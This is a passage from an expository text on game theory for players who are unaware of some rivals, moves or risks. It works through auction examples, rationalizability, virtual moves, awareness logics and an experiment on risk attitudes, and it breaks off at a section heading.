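which is 23/96, or about 0.240. The total is 0.451. If all three bidders had known about each other, it would have been 0.500.

Bidder 1 also loses some auctions in which he has the highest value. With value *v*, he bids *v*/2, the same as a rival with value 3*v*/4, so he wins only if both rivals have values below 3*v*/4. This happens with probability 9*v*²/16, while he has the highest value with probability *v*². The difference is 7*v*²/16. Since *v*² averages 1/3, he has the highest value but loses in 7/48 of all auctions, or about 15 percent.

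Most of the seller's loss comes from bidder 1's low bids, and the rest comes from his rivals' reaction to them. The middle column below shows this with a case where bidders 2 and 3 wrongly believe the auction is an ordinary one with three aware bidders, and so bid 2*v*/3 at every value.

| Average per auction | Everyone aware | Bidder 1 unaware, others do not know | Bidder 1 unaware, others know |
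|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's income | 0.500 | 0.468 | 0.451 |
| Bidder 1's profit | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Profit of bidder 2, and of bidder 3 | 0.083 | 0.099 | 0.108 |
| Value of the object to the winner | 0.750 | 0.737 | 0.737 |

In a single sale the effect can be larger. If the three values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, bidder 1 bids 0.45 and bidder 2 wins with a bid of about 0.52. If everyone had been aware, bidder 1 would have won with a bid of 0.60.

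Bidder 1 expects to win half of all auctions but wins only 3/16 of them (about 19 percent). If the same people met repeatedly, he would probably notice. Čopič and Galeotti's concept excludes beliefs that experience contradicts. They show that with private values their equilibria give the same bids and payoffs as a Bayesian equilibrium of the true game, but they assume that everyone knows who the players are.

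### Which version of the theory covers the example

Halpern and Rêgo's version is limited to finite games, so it covers this auction only if values and bids are rounded. Two other versions describe the auction more directly. In Feinberg's games of incomplete information with unawareness, each type has its own picture of who is bidding and how values are distributed. His condition on missing players also holds, since every outcome bidder 1 considers is an outcome of the full auction in which bidder 3 bids nothing. But Feinberg also assumes a finite number of actions.

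Heifetz and colleagues set out Bayesian games with unawareness in 2007, and Meier and Schipper published a later version. In these games, a player can exist in some states and not in others. Bidder 1's beliefs then lie in a space of states described without reference to bidder 3. The general model of beliefs allows infinitely many states, but the 2007 proof that an equilibrium exists is again for finite games.

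That restriction matters in general. *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* gives an example with infinitely many types that has no measurable equilibrium, not even an approximate one, although the underlying game is finite. None of these theorems guarantees an equilibrium for a continuum of values and bids. The three-bidder auction does not need such a guarantee, because we can calculate the bids directly and check that each is a best response.

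### The same bidders in a second-price auction

Under second-price rules, bidder 1 bids his value *v*, as he would if he knew about bidder 3, because bidding one's value is a dominant strategy whoever the rivals are. Bidders 2 and 3 also bid their values, and knowing that bidder 1 is unaware of bidder 3 doesn't change their bids. The bidder with the highest value always wins, and the seller earns 0.500 on average.

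Bidder 1's forecast is still wrong. With value *v*, he expects to win with probability *v* and to pay *v*/2 on average when he does, for an expected profit of *v*²/2. In fact, he wins only if both rivals have values below his, which happens with probability *v*², and he then pays 2*v*/3 on average, so his true expected profit is *v*³/3. With a value of 0.9, he expects 0.405 and should expect 0.243. Averaged over all his possible values, he expects 1/6 and gets 1/12, so he would be willing to pay up to twice what taking part is worth to him. A seller could exploit this with an entry fee.

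Second-price rules protect bidder 1 only if values are private. If the object were a crate of used phones with the same unknown value to everyone, he would need to know how many rivals he had beaten to infer the phones' value from winning. Because he has overlooked a rival, he would allow too little for the winner's curse, and his bid would be wrong under second-price rules too.

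## Predicting play without assuming an equilibrium

The generalized Nash equilibrium of the three-bidder first-price auction gives a reasonable forecast of bidder 1's bid in the first sale. It is of little use for predicting his bid in the hundredth, because by then he will probably have noticed that he wins far less often than he expected.

Economists usually defend equilibrium as the result of learning, in which people play the same game many times and adjust to each other until they have no reason to adjust further. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, argues that this defence fails when players can discover through play something they had not thought of. In his example, a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. The agent has three ways of doing the job, but she has thought of only two. She would be better off delegating if he chose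 either of those two, so she delegates. The agent picks the third way, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her a payoff of 0.

Every solution concept that economists had proposed for games with unawareness predicts this outcome. But it can happen only once, because the principal then knows about the third way and does the job herself next time. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying". The principal's discovery adds a possibility to those she considers, whereas ordinary learning rules possibilities out.

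Heifetz and colleagues had already abandoned equilibrium for a related reason. Every increase in awareness comes as a surprise, and they doubted that players would already have a convention for how to play afterwards. They proposed a method that requires less of the players.

### Reasoning in rounds

A strategy is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of strategies that are not a best response to any belief still allowed. David Pearce extended this idea in 1984 to games with several moves, and Heifetz and colleagues extended it to unaware players. At first, a player may hold any belief about the others that fits what she has seen. After each round of removal, she must believe that the others are using surviving strategies, as long as some of those could have led to what she has seen.

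Their opening example is the one with two friends and a Mozart concert. I'll call the friend with the car Ivy and the other Tom, and list Ivy's payoff first.

| | Tom: Bach | Tom: Stravinsky | Tom: Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy: Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Ivy: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ivy: Mozart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Suppose first that the Mozart concert is in another town and Tom needs Ivy's car to get there. He knows this, and he sees whether she lends it.

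1. With the car, Tom goes to Mozart, which pays him at least 4, while nothing else pays more than 3. Without it, he could reasonably go to either of the other concerts. Ivy would not keep the car and then go to Mozart, since she would get 0.
2. Ivy now expects Tom to go to Mozart if he has the car. Lending it and joining him there is worth 2 to her. Keeping it and going to Stravinsky is worth at most 1, so she rules that out. Keeping it and going to Bach is worth 3 if Tom goes too, so it makes sense if she thinks the chance of that is at least two thirds. (The paper's appendix puts this at one quarter, which is the point at which Bach beats Stravinsky for her. The same strategies survive.)
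3. If Ivy keeps the car, Tom reasons that she has given up a payoff of 2, which makes sense only if she is going to Bach. So he goes to Bach.
4. Ivy foresees this, keeps the car and gets 3.

Suppose instead that the Mozart concert is nearby but Tom has never heard of it, and Ivy can tell him. The first two rounds work as before, with telling him in place of lending the car. The third round removes nothing, because the game Tom has in mind has only two concerts and nothing for Ivy to tell him, so he cannot ask why she kept quiet. As far as he knows, she might go to Bach or Stravinsky, so he might go to either. Three outcomes survive. Ivy may tell him, and both hear Mozart, or she may say nothing and go to Bach, while Tom goes to either Bach or Stravinsky.

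Unawareness does not always make predictions vaguer. Heifetz and colleagues mention games in which more outcomes survive when a move is unavailable than when a player is unaware of it. In finite games, at least one strategy always survives for each player. An analyst who doubts that bidders think four steps ahead can stop after two rounds of elimination, since each round gives its own prediction.

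### Explaining a surprising move

In the third round, Tom looked for a sensible reason for what Ivy had done. Heifetz and colleagues assume that players always do this. When a move surprises a player, they adopt the most rational explanation that fits it, and conclude that the opponent is irrational only if no other explanation is left.

Their second example shows how much this depends on what the player has in mind. A decision maker must choose between policies 0 and 1 after an expert who knows the facts recommends one. Both lose 1 if she chooses the wrong policy, and the expert loses another 10 for recommending the wrong one. She is sure that policy 0 is right, but the expert recommends policy 1.

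If she had considered the circumstances in which policy 1 is right and given them probability zero, she now changes her mind, because nothing else would explain the advice. If she has never thought of those circumstances, she can't explain the advice, so she concludes that the expert has made a serious mistake and chooses policy 0. The surprise might instead lead her to imagine something new but wrong, such as circumstances in which the expert's interests are opposed to hers, and to ignore the advice for that reason.

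Ben and Cara, from the house auction, could differ in the same way. Suppose the house is sold in an open auction, and a local builder whom everyone trusts to know the property stops bidding at 80. Ben, who had been sure there was no right of way, now has good reason to think there is one. Cara has never thought of rights of way. She may decide the builder has run out of money, or start to worry about the foundations. An analyst who modelled her unawareness as assigning probability zero to a right of way would expect her to react like Ben.

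These examples also show why a full strategy belongs to the analyst's description of the game. Tom's includes going to Mozart if Ivy tells him about it, which he cannot plan before she does. Ivy's includes a choice for the game with only two concerts. She never believes she is playing that game, but Tom reasons about her choice in it when she says nothing. Heifetz and colleagues therefore say that a player does not "own" her full strategy at the start. It lists what she would do in each state of mind, including those that only other people attribute to her.

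### Cautious bidders

Ordinary rationalizability allows players to be certain about their rivals' strategies, so a bidder in a second-price auction who is certain that her rival will bid 0 may bid above her own value. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) rules out such certainty. In each round of elimination, a player must give some probability to every surviving strategy of her rivals that fits what she has seen. In a second-price auction, only bidding one's value then survives the first round.

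In a 2011 working paper on the same concept, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper prove that the ordinary version allows every course of play that the cautious version allows, although the cautious version can keep strategies that the ordinary version removes. Schipper (2011), in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*, shows that an analyst can find both sets of strategies by repeatedly deleting dominated ones. The analyst deletes strategies that are strictly worse than some alternative once play has reached a given point and, for the cautious version, also deletes weakly dominated ones.

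In first-price auctions, even the cautious version gives only limits on the bids. Take bidder 1 with a value of 0.8, who believes that he has one rival. The first round removes bids of 0.8 or more, which cannot earn anything. In the second round, he can count on his rival bidding less than her value. A bid of 0.40 therefore wins at least whenever her value is below 0.40, and earns him at least

0.40 × (0.8 − 0.40) = 0.16.

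A bid above 0.64 would earn bidder 1 less than 0.16 even if it always won, so he never bids more than 0.64. Further rounds lower this ceiling only to about 0.62. If he knew about bidder 3, the second round would give a ceiling of 0.72. The equilibrium bid of 0.40 is well below the ceiling, and predicting it requires also assuming that bidder 1 correctly guesses how a rival in his imagined auction would bid.

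### How play changes what players have in mind

Schipper's paper on discovery follows players from one round of a game to the next. The analyst starts with the game as each player sees it and works out which strategies are rationalizable. The analyst then notes everything each player becomes aware of during actual play, including when the result appears at the end. Players discover things only from moves that were actually made. The next round's game has the same moves and payoffs, but each player is aware of those discoveries from the start.

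In a finite game, this process always stops. Players in the model never forget, so each change adds to what somebody is aware of, and the players' awareness can grow only finitely many times. Schipper calls the game at which the process stops "self-confirming".

Some players may still be unaware of something when the process settles. In an extended version of the delegation example, the principal has a special reply to one of the agent's two ordinary ways of doing the job. This reply would give both of them their best result, but the agent has never thought of it, and he never sees it because he prefers his third way. After one round the principal knows about everything and does the job herself, while the agent still doesn't know about the reply. If he had once tried that ordinary way by mistake, he would have discovered the reply, and they would have settled on the result that is best for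 both. The principal would then never have learned of the third way. Similarly, bidders in an auction might never discover that the seller is willing to split a lot if none of them asks.

A player may also make a move in order to reveal it. Schipper considers two people who want to meet at one of two places but disagree about which. Player 1 also has a safe option worth 2, which player 2 has never thought of. They play twice. In the first round, player 1 takes the safe option, which makes player 2 aware of it. In the second round, player 1 turns it down. Player 2 now reasons, as Tom did about the car, that player 1 would give up 2 only to go to the place player 1 prefers, so player 2 goes there too.

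Once the game is self-confirming, players can learn about each other in the ordinary way. Schipper's equilibrium for this stage has three conditions:

- No player's awareness changes during play.
- Each player's moves are best responses to that player's beliefs.
- What each player observes does not contradict those beliefs.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, players may still be wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes. The original delegation game has no such equilibrium, because playing it changes what the principal is aware of. Schipper proves that rationalizable play of any finite game can lead to a self-confirming game, which has a self-confirming equilibrium in rationalizable strategies.

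The proof has to connect rationalizability, which removes whole strategies, with Schipper's equilibrium, which specifies the probability of each move at each point. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, if players remember everything, any lottery over whole strategies has an equivalent that randomizes separately at each move. Foo and Schipper extend this theorem to players whose awareness can grow but who never make up past events.

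Their example shows what goes wrong without this condition. A player chooses *a* or *b*, and after *b* he chooses *a*′ or *b*′. Half the time he follows the strategy "*a*, but *a*′ if I ever get to the second choice", and half the time "*b*, then *b*′". In the game he has in mind, only the second strategy leads to the second choice, so the move-by-move description gives *a* and *b* even odds at the first choice and *b*′ for certain at the second. Now suppose that a rival's move, which he has never thought of, takes him straight to the second choice, and he wrongly concludes that he chose *b*. He then plays *a*′ half the time, but the move-by-move description still gives *b*′ for certain.

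Kuhn also proved the converse, that if the two descriptions always agree then the players remember everything. Foo and Schipper find that with unawareness this holds only under a strong extra condition, which keeps each player's awareness constant throughout any course of play. Sales in which bidders read notices or see new tactics would not meet this condition. An analyst with records of what bidders did on each screen can use the theorem to tell when move-by-move frequencies can stand in for a mixture of whole strategies.

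### What a repeated auction reveals

Whether bidder 1 ever discovers bidder 3 depends on what the auction site shows him. If the site names the winner, he learns about her the first time she wins.

Suppose instead that the site tells each bidder only whether he or she has won. Bidder 1 can still learn how often each bid wins and choose the most profitable one, as in the earlier calculation with the distribution of the highest rival bid. If the others do the same, play can settle with all three bidding two thirds of their values, as they would if everyone were aware. The seller's average income is then 0.500 instead of 0.451. Bidder 1 still believes that he has only one rival, and thinks that bidder 2 bids surprisingly high. Play can therefore settle under weaker conditions than Schipper's equilibrium, which in its general form requires bidder 1 to be right about how bidder 2 bids.

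Bidder 1 could notice a flaw in his explanation. A bid of *b* now wins only if both rivals have values below 3*b*/2, which happens with probability 9*b*²/4. If bidder 2 were his only rival and never bid more than her value, the bid would win with probability at least *b*. The actual probability is lower than that for any *b* below 4/9. A bid of 0.30, for instance, wins about 20 percent of the time instead of at least 30 percent. He can keep believing in a single rival only if he thinks she sometimes bids more than her value. Bidding software that only tracks results would not notice this, but a bidder who thinks about his rival's motives would have grounds to suspect that he has overlooked another rival.

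Repetition can therefore correct bids for an overlooked rival, but not, as in Cara's case, for an overlooked feature of the object.

### The case for generalized Nash equilibrium

Rêgo and Halpern accept that the learning defence fails when players can become aware of new moves, but they give two other reasons for using generalized Nash equilibrium. One is that if a game has only one such equilibrium, a player can work out the part that lies within his awareness without computing the rest.

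They also suggest thinking of each player with a particular awareness as a large population. Each round, a new person from each population plays once. Anyone who discovers something then leaves, so the game stays the same. This resembles an auction site where inexperienced bidders keep arriving and rarely come back. But it doesn't explain where newcomers get their expectations. Bidder 1 expects bidder 2 to bid half her value, and newcomers could not have learned this by watching earlier sales, because bidder 2 knows about bidder 3 and never bids that way.

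The stronger, practical argument for generalized Nash equilibrium is that it always exists and gives one consistent description of what everyone does in every game that anyone believes in. Schipper's equilibrium may not exist until play has settled, and rationalizability often leaves a range of predictions.

Generalized Nash equilibrium is close to rationalizability in games where everyone moves once, at the same time, and is aware of every move. To show that an equilibrium can produce any list of rationalizable strategies, Rêgo and Halpern give each player a private version of the game. It opens with a chance move that selects the others' strategies, with probabilities that make the player's own strategy a best response. They prove that, in games built this way, every equilibrium in which players don't randomize uses only rationalizable strategies. An analyst who uses equilibrium has to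 specify each player's beliefs in the game itself, while one who uses rationalizability considers every belief consistent with common knowledge of rationality. Outside this class of games, neither concept's predictions always include the other's.

### Choosing a method for an auction

For a one-off sale of an unusual object, such as a house with an obscure legal problem, bidders have no record to learn from, and their awareness may change during the sale. Prudent rationalizability suits this case. The analyst should go through each move that bidders will see, ask what explanations each of them could think of, and report the range of bids consistent with those explanations. A seller who needs a single figure, perhaps to set a reserve price, can calculate generalized Nash equilibria for several plausible belief maps. If the figure changes a lot from one map to another, finding out what bidders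 are aware of is more useful than refining the calculation.

For an advertising auction that runs millions of times a day, the analyst should begin with what bidders can see in the results. Regular bidders have probably discovered anything that appears there, so a model of low-regret bidding or a self-confirming equilibrium is more suitable than an equilibrium based on first impressions. Bidders are then most likely to remain unaware of moves that nobody makes and features that never appear in the results.

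Schipper's process is only a rough guide to such markets. In it, the same players play every round and care only about the current one, whereas advertisers come and go and plan ahead. He notes that with changing opponents, each player would also have to keep track of how awareness is spread across the population. His theorem does not establish how many rounds the process takes.

The process is most useful just after a site changes its rules. The analyst can predict the first day's bids from what bidders are aware of at that point, list what those bids and results will reveal, and solve the game again with bidders aware of this too. Comparing the solutions shows which early results will last and which will disappear once bidders have seen each other play.

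## Modelling players who suspect they are missing something

In the three-bidder auction, bidder 1 could win so rarely that he began to suspect he had overlooked a rival. The games described so far cannot represent this suspicion, because in them bidder 1 either believes he is in an auction without bidder 3 or believes he is in one with her. They also cannot represent Dan, the house buyer who had never thought of a right of way but expected an old house to have problems he had not thought of.

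Awareness of unawareness can change what people do. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a war in which one side cannot imagine the enemy's new technology but believes the enemy has something in reserve, and so becomes more willing to propose peace. They also point out that a person may delay a decision because she might learn of options she cannot yet describe.

### Virtual moves

Halpern and Rêgo model a player's suspicion that she is missing something by adding virtual moves to her own game tree. A virtual move stands for a move that she suspects exists but cannot describe. She attaches to it whatever she thinks would follow. If she has no idea how play would continue, the branch ends there with her guess at the payoffs.

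Suppose that A, in the small game, has never thought of B's move down but suspects that B has some reply other than going across. A's game then has three courses of play.

| Course of play | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 1 | 1 |
| Across, then across | 0 | 2 |
| Across, then the virtual move | A's guess | A's guess |

A also has to guess B's payoff, because B will use the unknown reply only if B gains by it. Suppose A guesses that the unknown reply would give B 3, so that B would prefer it to going across. If A expects to get 1.5 from that reply, A goes across, B goes down, and their actual payoffs are 2 and 3. If A expects −5, A goes down and each gets 1. A commander who offers peace for fear of an unknown weapon reasons as A does in this second case. If A thought the unknown reply would give B less than 2, the suspicion would not change A's choice.

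A player may place virtual moves at several points in the tree, and more than one at the same point. She may assign them to another player, to chance, or to herself if she expects to discover new options. Up to the first virtual move, her tree must still fit the real game, so that the right player moves at each point and every ordinary move is one that this player really has. After a virtual move, these restrictions no longer apply, and the rest of the branch may bear no relation to what would really happen. Her suspicion may also be false. The modeler's game never contains virtual moves, because it represents the view of an all-knowing observer.

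Virtual moves also soften the rule that a player cannot think others are aware of more than she is. She can now believe that a rival knows of some move she has missed, although she still cannot know which move it is.

Halpern and Rêgo glue the games together as before to prove that every game of this kind has a generalized Nash equilibrium. This works because a player's game is an ordinary finite tree once she has filled in the payoffs after the virtual moves. A virtual move that A gives to B stays in the glued game only if it also appears in the game that A thinks B believes in. The theorem guarantees that the players' plans fit their guesses, even when the guesses are poor.

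Halpern and Rêgo require every player in a subjective game to be real, and mention virtual players only as a possible extension. Bidder 1 can manage without them, because he knows that an overlooked rival would bid. Suppose his value is 0.8, he thinks there is a 50% chance of a third bidder, and he assumes that bidder 2 thinks so too. His bid then rises from 0.40 to about 0.46 under the formula for an unknown number of rivals. An overlooked feature of the object is harder to deal with, because a bidder cannot say how it would affect him.

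### Chess and short sight

Chess players know every legal move, but they cannot work out all the consequences. Halpern and Rêgo suggest treating this inability as a kind of unawareness. A virtual move then stands for everything after the point where a player stops calculating, and the payoff after it is the player's assessment of the position. Halpern and Rêgo consider this a much more reasonable description of chess than the complete game tree. Chess programs have long worked in a similar way, searching the tree to a certain depth and scoring the positions they reach.

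*Short Sight in Extensive Games* (Grossi and Turrini, 2012) models players with limited foresight. At each point in the game, the player about to move sees only some of the possible continuations, each of finite length, and perhaps none of the endings. The player ranks the positions in view by a fixed list of priorities. A chess player's list might put checkmate first, then a draw, then having more pieces.

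In their example, Black has a king and a pawn two steps from promotion, and White has a king and two pawns. Black looks two moves ahead, sees that pushing the pawn will soon produce a queen, and pushes it. White brings up the king, which leaves Black no legal move except to promote the pawn. White then checkmates with a pawn move.

To solve such a game, the analyst works backwards from the furthest positions that the first player can see and records that player's best first move. The analyst then repeats this from the next position, using the next player's view. The visible part of the tree is always finite, so the method always gives an answer, and Grossi and Turrini use this to prove that an equilibrium exists. They also show that these games are a special class of Halpern and Rêgo's games in which each player may believe in a different underlying game.

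Short sight fits a bidder who wants one lamp when two identical ones are being auctioned, one today and one tomorrow, and who bids her full value today because she has not planned as far as tomorrow. It does not fit Dan, because Grossi and Turrini's players judge the positions they can see and make no allowance for what they might be missing, whereas Dan can put a cost on what he might be missing.

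### An inspection for unknown problems

Suppose Dan is considering a boat in a second-price auction. It is worth 100 to him if the listing is complete. He thinks there is a 30 percent chance of some problem that is not in the listing and that he has not thought of, and he guesses that it would cost him 40 on average. In his game tree, chance makes a virtual move with probability 0.3, after which the boat is worth 60. On average it is worth

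0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88,

so he bids 88. He expects the highest rival bid to be 90, and he assumes that his rivals know no more about the boat than he does. At that price he never buys.

A surveyor offers to go over the whole boat for 5 and would find any problem. With probability 0.7 the surveyor finds nothing, and Dan then bids 100, pays 90 and gains 10. Otherwise he does not buy. His expected gain is

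0.7 × 10 − 5 = 2.

This is slightly too low if some problems are small, because a boat with a fault costing 4 would still be worth buying at 90.

Cara, who suspects nothing, would consider the survey a waste of 5. If Dan's guesses are accurate, the three ways of bidding compare as follows.

| Bidder | What happens | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Cara | Bids 100 and pays 90 for a boat worth 88 on average | −2 |
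| Dan without a survey | Bids 88 and loses | 0 |
| Dan with a survey | Buys only if the surveyor finds nothing | 2 |

Dan should pay for the survey only if he is moderately suspicious. Let *p* be the probability he gives to an unknown problem. His average gain is 10 − 40*p* if he buys without a survey, and 10(1 − *p*) − 5, or 5 − 10*p*, if he pays for one. If *p* is below one sixth, he does best to buy the boat without a survey. If *p* is between one sixth and one half, he should pay for the survey. If *p* is above one half, he should stay away, because the surveyor would find a problem too often to justify the fee.

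A less thorough surveyor may also be worth hiring. If the surveyor misses a fraction *m* of problems, whatever their size, Dan sometimes pays 90 for a boat worth 60, and his expected gain falls to 2 − 9*m*. The survey pays for itself as long as the surveyor catches at least seven problems in nine.

Suspicion can also justify asking or waiting. Asking the seller a general question, such as whether there is anything else a buyer should know, would be worth 7 to Dan if sellers always answered fully, though a seller may have reasons not to. Waiting is also worth 7, minus Dan's loss from a month without a boat, if the maker will offer an identical boat next month and early buyers will have reported any design fault by then.

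### Knowing that something is missing

Dan's suspicion is compatible with KU introspection because it is not about anything in particular. To reason about it formally, we need a logic that can express sentences such as "there is something I am unaware of".

In 2009 Halpern and Rêgo published a logic that can express a player's suspicion that she is missing something. It adds the phrase "there is a sentence such that" to Fagin and Halpern's model, which gives each person a list of the sentences she is aware of. Even if her list has no sentence about rights of way, it can include "there is a sentence that I am not aware of", which is true whenever the list is incomplete. She can therefore know that she is missing something without knowing what it is.

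Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, point out that a person in this logic cannot be uncertain whether she is aware of everything. Her list is the same in all the states she considers possible, and so is the stock of sentences that exist, so the list is either complete in all of those states or incomplete in all of them. The logic therefore cannot represent Dan, who gives a 30 percent chance to having missed something. Halpern and Rêgo removed the restriction in 2013 by letting the stock of sentences vary from state to state.

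The 2009 logic allows the phrase "there is a sentence such that", which lets it express so much that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it is valid. In 2007 Thomas Ågotnes and Natasha Alechina presented a smaller logic for which such a procedure exists. It replaces the general phrase with two specific ones, "she is aware of everything" and "she is aware of everything that he is aware of". With these, a bidder can still state that the seller is aware of something she is unaware of.

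### Putting a value on the unknown

These logics can describe Dan's suspicion without contradiction, but to choose a bid he also needs a probability that he is missing something and a value for whatever it is. Karni and Vierø show how an observer could in principle infer both from a person's choices.

One way to model this suspicion is to add "none of the above" to the list of known consequences. A state then specifies which consequence each available action would have. For example, a patient can choose between two medications, each of which may succeed or fail. With "none of the above" included, each medication has three possible results, so there are nine states, four of which involve only known results.

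Karni and Vierø prove that if a person's choices among bets meet certain consistency conditions, she behaves as if she had a probability for every state, a utility for each known consequence, and a utility for the unknown. A low utility for the unknown represents fear of it, and a high one represents excitement. Dan's bid has this form, with a probability of 0.3 and a value of 60 for the unknown. A treasure hunter at a sale of unopened storage lockers might use the same probability but value the unknown at 110, and so bid 103 for contents that would be worth 100 if the seller's list were complete.

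The theory also covers how beliefs should change after a discovery. Suppose a buyer gives a probability of 0.5 to a boat being sound, 0.2 to a leak and 0.3 to something unknown. She then learns of a new kind of problem, a fire risk in the batteries. According to Karni and Vierø, she should still consider a sound boat two and a half times as likely as a leak, because the discovery is no evidence about either. The theory leaves open whether her remaining suspicion should rise or fall. Explorers who found a new region had fewer left to find, but the discovery of atoms or of the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had thought to ask. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the framework to decisions over long periods, which would suit a dealer who bids every week.

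A bidder may be unable to settle on 30 percent or any other single figure. Walker and Dietz (2011), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, study people like this, whose beliefs do not reduce to one probability distribution. They characterize ignorance aversion, a dislike of the uncertainty that comes from factors one is unaware of. If Dan thought the chance of an unknown problem might be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, with an average of 30, ignorance aversion would lead him to bid less than 88.

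### Learning from past surprises

The obvious basis for Dan's 30 percent is his own past surprises. Grant and Quiggin build their theory on this idea in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (2009). In their model, a person believes a statement if it is true in every course of play that she considers possible. She can never believe, in this strict sense, that there is something she is unaware of, because she is aware of everything in her own picture of the game, and a statement about what lies outside that picture is neither true nor false within it. Halpern and Rêgo reach a different result because states in their logic may contain sentences that are missing from the person's list.

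Grant and Quiggin therefore turn from belief to induction, which they say can support a claim in two ways. The first is from history, when the claim has been true in the past and never false. Everyone has repeatedly become aware of new possibilities, so everyone has grounds to expect more. The second is from other people, when the claim is true of some of them and false of none. A bidder who can see that each of his rivals has missed something has grounds to think he has too.

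They suggest that a sensible person might rule out an action when induction supports the claim that it will have unforeseen consequences. Their example is the sale of a firm at a price of 1. Only the buyer has thought of a business opportunity that would raise the firm's value, and only the owner has thought of a lawsuit that would lower it. Both want to trade, and in one equilibrium they do. If both follow the cautious rule, they don't trade.

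This test of support gives only a yes or a no. If 15 of the last 50 boats that Dan's friends bought had unlisted problems, the claim that a purchase brings a surprise has been true in some cases and false in others, so induction in this sense supports neither it nor its opposite. The frequency, 15 in 50, is more useful to a bidder. In Grant and Quiggin's later decision theory, as Karni and Vierø describe it, people rank every action that might bring a bad surprise below every action that can bring no surprise, so Dan would refuse the boat at any price, however small his suspicion. Karni and Vierø instead assign a single utility to the unknown, which lets him weigh the risk against a discount.

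### Is a virtual move only an ordinary move with an odd label?

A sceptic could object that Dan's virtual move is an ordinary chance move with a vague name and an invented payoff. This is true as far as his bid is concerned, since a buyer who thought there was a 30 percent chance of an engine fault costing 40 would also bid 88. Halpern and Rêgo's existence proof depends on this similarity, because they treat the completed tree as an ordinary game.

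A guarantee that covers only the engine would raise the boat's value by 12 for the buyer who is worried about the engine. It would add nothing for Dan, who suspects there is something he has not thought of. Dan would pay for a general guarantee or a full survey, while the other buyer needs only an engine test.

Karni and Vierø describe choices that would reveal a suspicion like Dan's. A patient would rather bet that a new medication will succeed than that an old one will, but she takes the old one herself. If she thought success and failure were the only possible outcomes, she would take the medication she prefers to bet on. So she must think that something else could happen, and that it is more likely with the new medication.

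Karni and Vierø give two reasons why "something else" cannot be added to success and failure as a third consequence in the standard theory. First, the standard theory requires people to rank every conceivable bet, including one that pays "none of the above" for certain, and nobody could settle that bet if there turned out to be nothing unknown. Karni and Vierø therefore allow bets to pay the unknown consequence only in states where somebody has discovered one. Second, the standard theory fixes the list of states in advance, so it cannot represent the probability of a discovery or a change in that probability afterwards.

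A discovery also has different effects in the two cases. When the surveyor finds an engine fault, the buyer who was worried about the engine learns which branch of her tree she is on. When A first sees B go down in the small game, A replaces the virtual move with a new branch that has its own name and payoffs, and revises the guessed payoff from −5 to 2.

The invented payoff is a more serious worry, because nothing in the tree justifies it. In some decisions its exact size hardly matters. With a 30 percent suspicion, Dan should pay for the survey as long as he thinks an unknown problem would cost more than about 27 on average. Below that, he would do better to buy the boat unseen. In other decisions the result depends on that size, as with A's choice between going across and going down. Chess players also invent their assessments of positions, and these can be wrong, as Black's rule of preferring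 more pieces is in Grossi and Turrini's example. But they can test their assessments over many games, and a dealer who has bought fifty boats can check the guess against experience. For a buyer who has never bought one, the analyst can only try a range of guesses and report which decisions stay the same.

### Does a surprise change attitudes to risk?

Theories of unawareness usually assume that a discovery changes what a person has in mind but not how she feels about risk. Karni and Vierø need this assumption to connect a person's choices before and after a discovery. Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, tested it with 437 participants at the University of California, Davis.

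Each participant made 48 choices between a lottery and a sure payment, in three phases of 16. The sure payments ran from $9.00 to $16.50 in steps of 50 cents, in random order. In the first and third phases, everyone faced the same lottery, which paid $0, $4, $13, $14 or $21 and was worth $13.39 on average. The second phase used a different lottery, which paid $0, $8, $14, $20 or $25 and was worth $13.00 on average. Different groups saw different amounts of information about it.

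| Group | What participants saw in the second phase | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Control | All five outcomes and their likelihoods | 108 |
| Unaware | Only the three highest outcomes, with no sign of others | 82 |
| Aware of a known number of gaps | The three highest outcomes and two columns of question marks | 81 |
| Aware of an unknown number of gaps | The three highest outcomes and a question mark followed by dots | 86 |
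| Ambiguity | All five outcomes, without likelihoods for the two lowest | 80 |

Ma and Schipper described likelihoods in relative terms, for instance that one payment was twice as likely as another, because ordinary probabilities that added up to less than one would have revealed that something was missing. The three outcomes that the unaware group saw averaged $17.32, more than any of the sure payments. When the lottery produced a hidden outcome, a notice in red announced a surprise, and that outcome stayed on the screen from then on.

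Ma and Schipper estimated the sure payment that each participant valued as much as the lottery in the first phase, and again in the third. A lower payment in the third phase would mean that the participant had become more cautious. Neither the unaware group nor either of the two groups that knew about gaps differed significantly from the control group in these payments or in their change from the first phase to the third. The ambiguity group did show a significant change, but only among the 138 participants who chose consistently in both phases.

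This is weak evidence that attitudes to risk stay the same. Ma and Schipper expected to find an effect and designed the test so that only finding one would be informative. They tried only one lottery, nobody could lose money, and a hidden $0 in a laboratory is a mild surprise compared with a war or a financial crisis. About 40 percent of participants switched back and forth between the lottery and the sure payments in the third phase, which makes the estimates noisy. The average estimates, about $7, are also below the lowest sure payment on offer, so their scale is doubtful.

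The earlier experiment that inspired this one found that people became more cautious after facing lotteries with hidden outcomes. Ma and Schipper think the earlier experiment's design may explain the difference in results. Its later lotteries had two outcomes and its earlier ones seven, so participants may have thought that the experimenters were still hiding something. Their suspicion would then have grown while their attitude to risk stayed the same. The same explanation may apply when a bidder offers less after a nasty surprise. If Dan's next boat is also worth 100 as listed, a rise in his suspicion from 30 to 40 percent alone would lower his bid from 88 to 84.

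## Checking an online auction for moves and rules that bidders overlook

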